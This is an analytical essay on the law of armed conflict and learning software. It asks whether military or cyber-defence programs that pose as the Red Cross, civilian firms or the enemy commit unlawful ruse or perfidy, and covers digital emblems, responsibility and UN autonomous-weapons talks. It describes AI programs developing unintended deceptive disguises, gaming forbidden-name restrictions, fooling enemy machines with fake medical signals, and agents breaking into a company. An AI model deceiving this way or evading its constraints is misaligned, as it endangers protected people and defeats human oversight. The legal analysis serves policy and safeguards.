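| The network poses as | Only to defend itself | To carry out an attack that kills |
|---|---|---|
| An invented military network | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |
| The Red Cross | Unlawful, if the rule covers digital signs | Also perfidy, if someone intended it |
| A civilian company | Probably lawful | Perfidy, if someone intended it |
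| The enemy | Disputed | Unlawful, if digital signs count as emblems |

The strict rule keeps misuse of the red cross rare so that the emblem stays believable, like the signal in the war game with weak and strong defenders. A human commander who misuses the emblem does so in one place, but software can repeat the misuse wherever it runs. If 99 aid networks show the emblem and a trained program copies it on one military network, an attacker who sees it can be 99% sure that it is genuine. If an army then installs the same program on 98 more military networks, the figure falls to 50%.

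### Deceiving only a machine

The attacker may also be a program, so a false emblem might never deceive a person. Kwik and Wiese think this makes no difference under Article 38, because misusing the emblem is itself the breach. Perfidy is a harder question, because Article 37 requires the deceiver to invite an adversary's confidence and lead the adversary to believe something.

Lawyers were debating whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy before anyone applied the question to learning systems. In one of CCDCOE's examples, hackers pose as a medical provider to take control of an enemy commander's insulin pump and kill the commander with an overdose. The pump accepts a false login, but no person is deceived. Price (2020) discusses a similar attack on pacemakers. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, records that most of its experts considered the pacemaker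 attack perfidy, while a minority held that confidence requires a human being. Price argues that the minority was right.

Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, also questioned whether a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag can form the belief that perfidy requires. The problem is smaller if a person operates the weapon remotely, because a false white flag then deceives that person.

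*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, June 2026), by Velenczei, Kwik and Samuel White, argues that deceiving a machine can be perfidy. In its example, a convoy of unmanned vehicles transmits medical codes. An enemy surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system holds fire. The convoy then launches armed drones that kill the defenders. The paper proposes that a machine relies on a signal, in the legal sense, if the signal causes it to give the protection the law requires.

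A machine that always respects medical signals is easy to exploit by faking them. A strong argument for outlawing this is that armies would otherwise have a reason to build machines that ignored medical signals, which would put real ambulances at greater risk.

By Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, the surveillance system has a false belief about the convoy. A court might still hesitate to convict someone on that basis, because courts tend to read criminal prohibitions narrowly. The proposal is therefore stronger as an account of what states must not do than as a ground for punishing individuals.

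White and co-authors would also count some signals as unlawful deception even though no person could recognise them. An attacker might transmit a signal that sounds like random noise but leads the enemy's software to classify a target as medical. Deception jammers already send false signals to enemy sensors, which is normally lawful. The attacker's signal would differ because it exploits a legal protection, but investigators might be unable to tell that from the signal alone.

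All of this concerns deliberate deception. White and co-authors leave open what should happen if a learning system develops a deception that no one intended. They also expect some states to blame the learning process for deception they had planned. Checking that excuse would require access to the system and its design records.

### Forbidden identities and signed emblems

Kwik and Wiese suggest training the defender not to imitate certain names, signs and internet addresses, which would still let it invent other defences. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult because such a program has a very large number of possible actions and observations. If the program keeps learning after deployment, new training could also weaken this restriction.

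Engineers could also subtract points for misuse during training, but the penalty has to be large. If the disguise gains the program 10 points per episode and the engineers' checks catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 100 points for the disguise to lower the program's average score.

A fixed guard program that checks every decoy before it goes live would be more reliable than either kind of training, but a list of forbidden names would leave a gap. A learning program barred from calling itself the Red Cross could learn that an invented medical charity deters almost as many attackers, since it is still rewarded for imitating whatever law-abiding enemies avoid. An approved list would close this gap by limiting the program to, say, fifty invented military systems that lawyers had already checked, although the program would lose some of the freedom that makes learning useful.

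The other remedy is to make the real emblem harder to forge. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation considered several designs for a digital emblem and chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which relies on digital certificates. A hospital's server presents an emblem with a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and other organisations can vouch for the holder. A defence program without the key could copy a picture of a red cross but not the signature. Kwik and Wiese consider it extremely unlikely that a program would forge such an emblem.

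The digital emblem is still in development. In January, *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) described the design as work in progress, and in June the requirements for an internet standard were still in draft (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Digital Emblems*, 2026). The project's second phase, meant to bring the emblem into operational use, began in Geneva on 9 July, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

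Forged emblems would also keep much of their value while signed ones are rare. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem, so a law-abiding attacker cannot assume that an unsigned red cross is false. That assumption would be reasonable only once nearly every protected network had a signed emblem, and even then an attacker would have to allow for exceptions.

Signatures prevent forgery, but they cannot make an attacker obey the law. Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem* (2023) reports a concern raised at a 2023 forum that the emblem would make hospitals more visible as targets. The emblem also would not stop programs from posing as civilian companies or as the enemy.

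### Responsibility when nobody chose the tactic

Suppose a military program has posed as the Red Cross for a week, although nobody told it to. The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. The program is not a member of the armed forces, but the officers who deployed it are.

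The general law of state responsibility leads to the same result. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Intent matters only if the rule that was broken requires it, and the ban on misusing the red cross emblem does not appear to. A state could therefore hardly excuse itself by showing that its operators did not intend what the program did.

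A state can more easily deny responsibility if a private contractor runs the program, because it is normally responsible for private conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct. One test, effective control, requires control over the entire course of the operation, although CCDCOE notes that lawyers disagree whether this is the right test. A state might claim that it could not control a disguise it had not foreseen, but the claim would be weaker if its own officers had approved how the program learns.

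The Protocol did not apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they belonged to a private company and acted in peacetime. The United States would not be responsible for the break-in merely because the company is American.

Commanders are harder to hold responsible. Article 86 makes them responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. Article 87 refers to members of the armed forces and other persons under a commander's control. Because software is not a person, these rules do not fit it directly.

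The commander's own choices may be enough, however. If the program adopts the disguise and the commander later reads about it in a log but leaves it in place, then from that point a person has decided to use the emblem. The case is harder if nobody reads the log. A court could then ask, by analogy with Article 86, whether the commander had information that should have prompted a check. Kwik and Wiese have made it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

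Criminal guilt requires more than a breach. Under Article 85, misuse of the red cross is a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, only if it is perfidious and wilful and causes death or serious injury. A purely defensive disguise would not normally qualify. According to Case Matrix Network, the International Criminal Court's statute covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture. Case Matrix Network found no international case law on the civil-war version of the crime.

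A developer who trains a program to feign medical status so that it can kill has the intent that perfidy requires, while one who never thought of the possibility does not. Many real cases would probably fall in between, such as that of a developer who saw the program pose as a hospital once in testing and released it anyway. White and co-authors ask what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply here, but do not propose one.

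A state could therefore be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty of it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, told Reuters that some people want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, because existing law binds states and individuals but not machines (bdnews24, 2026). For misuse of the red cross, the gap is in criminal punishment, but the state still has to stop the misuse and may owe compensation.

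### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Under the expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that an adaptive weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning", without human intervention.

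The draft did not define "mission parameters". If the term covers only limits such as the types of target, the area and the duration, a drone could still retrain how it evades jamming. If it also covers tactics, the drone could not make significant changes to them during a mission without a person's involvement. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the preceding clause lists targets, duration, area and number of engagements as the things states should limit.

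Another clause would prohibit using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The draft also called for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. If the weapon makes the modification itself, this provision raises the same problem as US approval rules.

The group adopted a final set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The clause on machine learning may therefore have been changed or removed since December. In den Bosch told the meeting that the final measures rest on a requirement that people can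 understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A weapon that rewrote its rules for selecting targets during a mission would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

The treaty's parties ended their review conference on 21 November by deciding to spend two more years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

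The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would need to define "unpredictable" carefully. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of any autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. A ban based on whether people can predict and limit a weapon's effects could allow a drone that picks its route at random but can fire only at radars in a fixed area. It could still prohibit a drone that can rewrite its own definition of a radar.

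Even a strong agreement would probably not cover the program that poses as the Red Cross. The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets, which a program that only defends a network does not do. Articles 37 to 39 would remain the main rules on the program's disguises.
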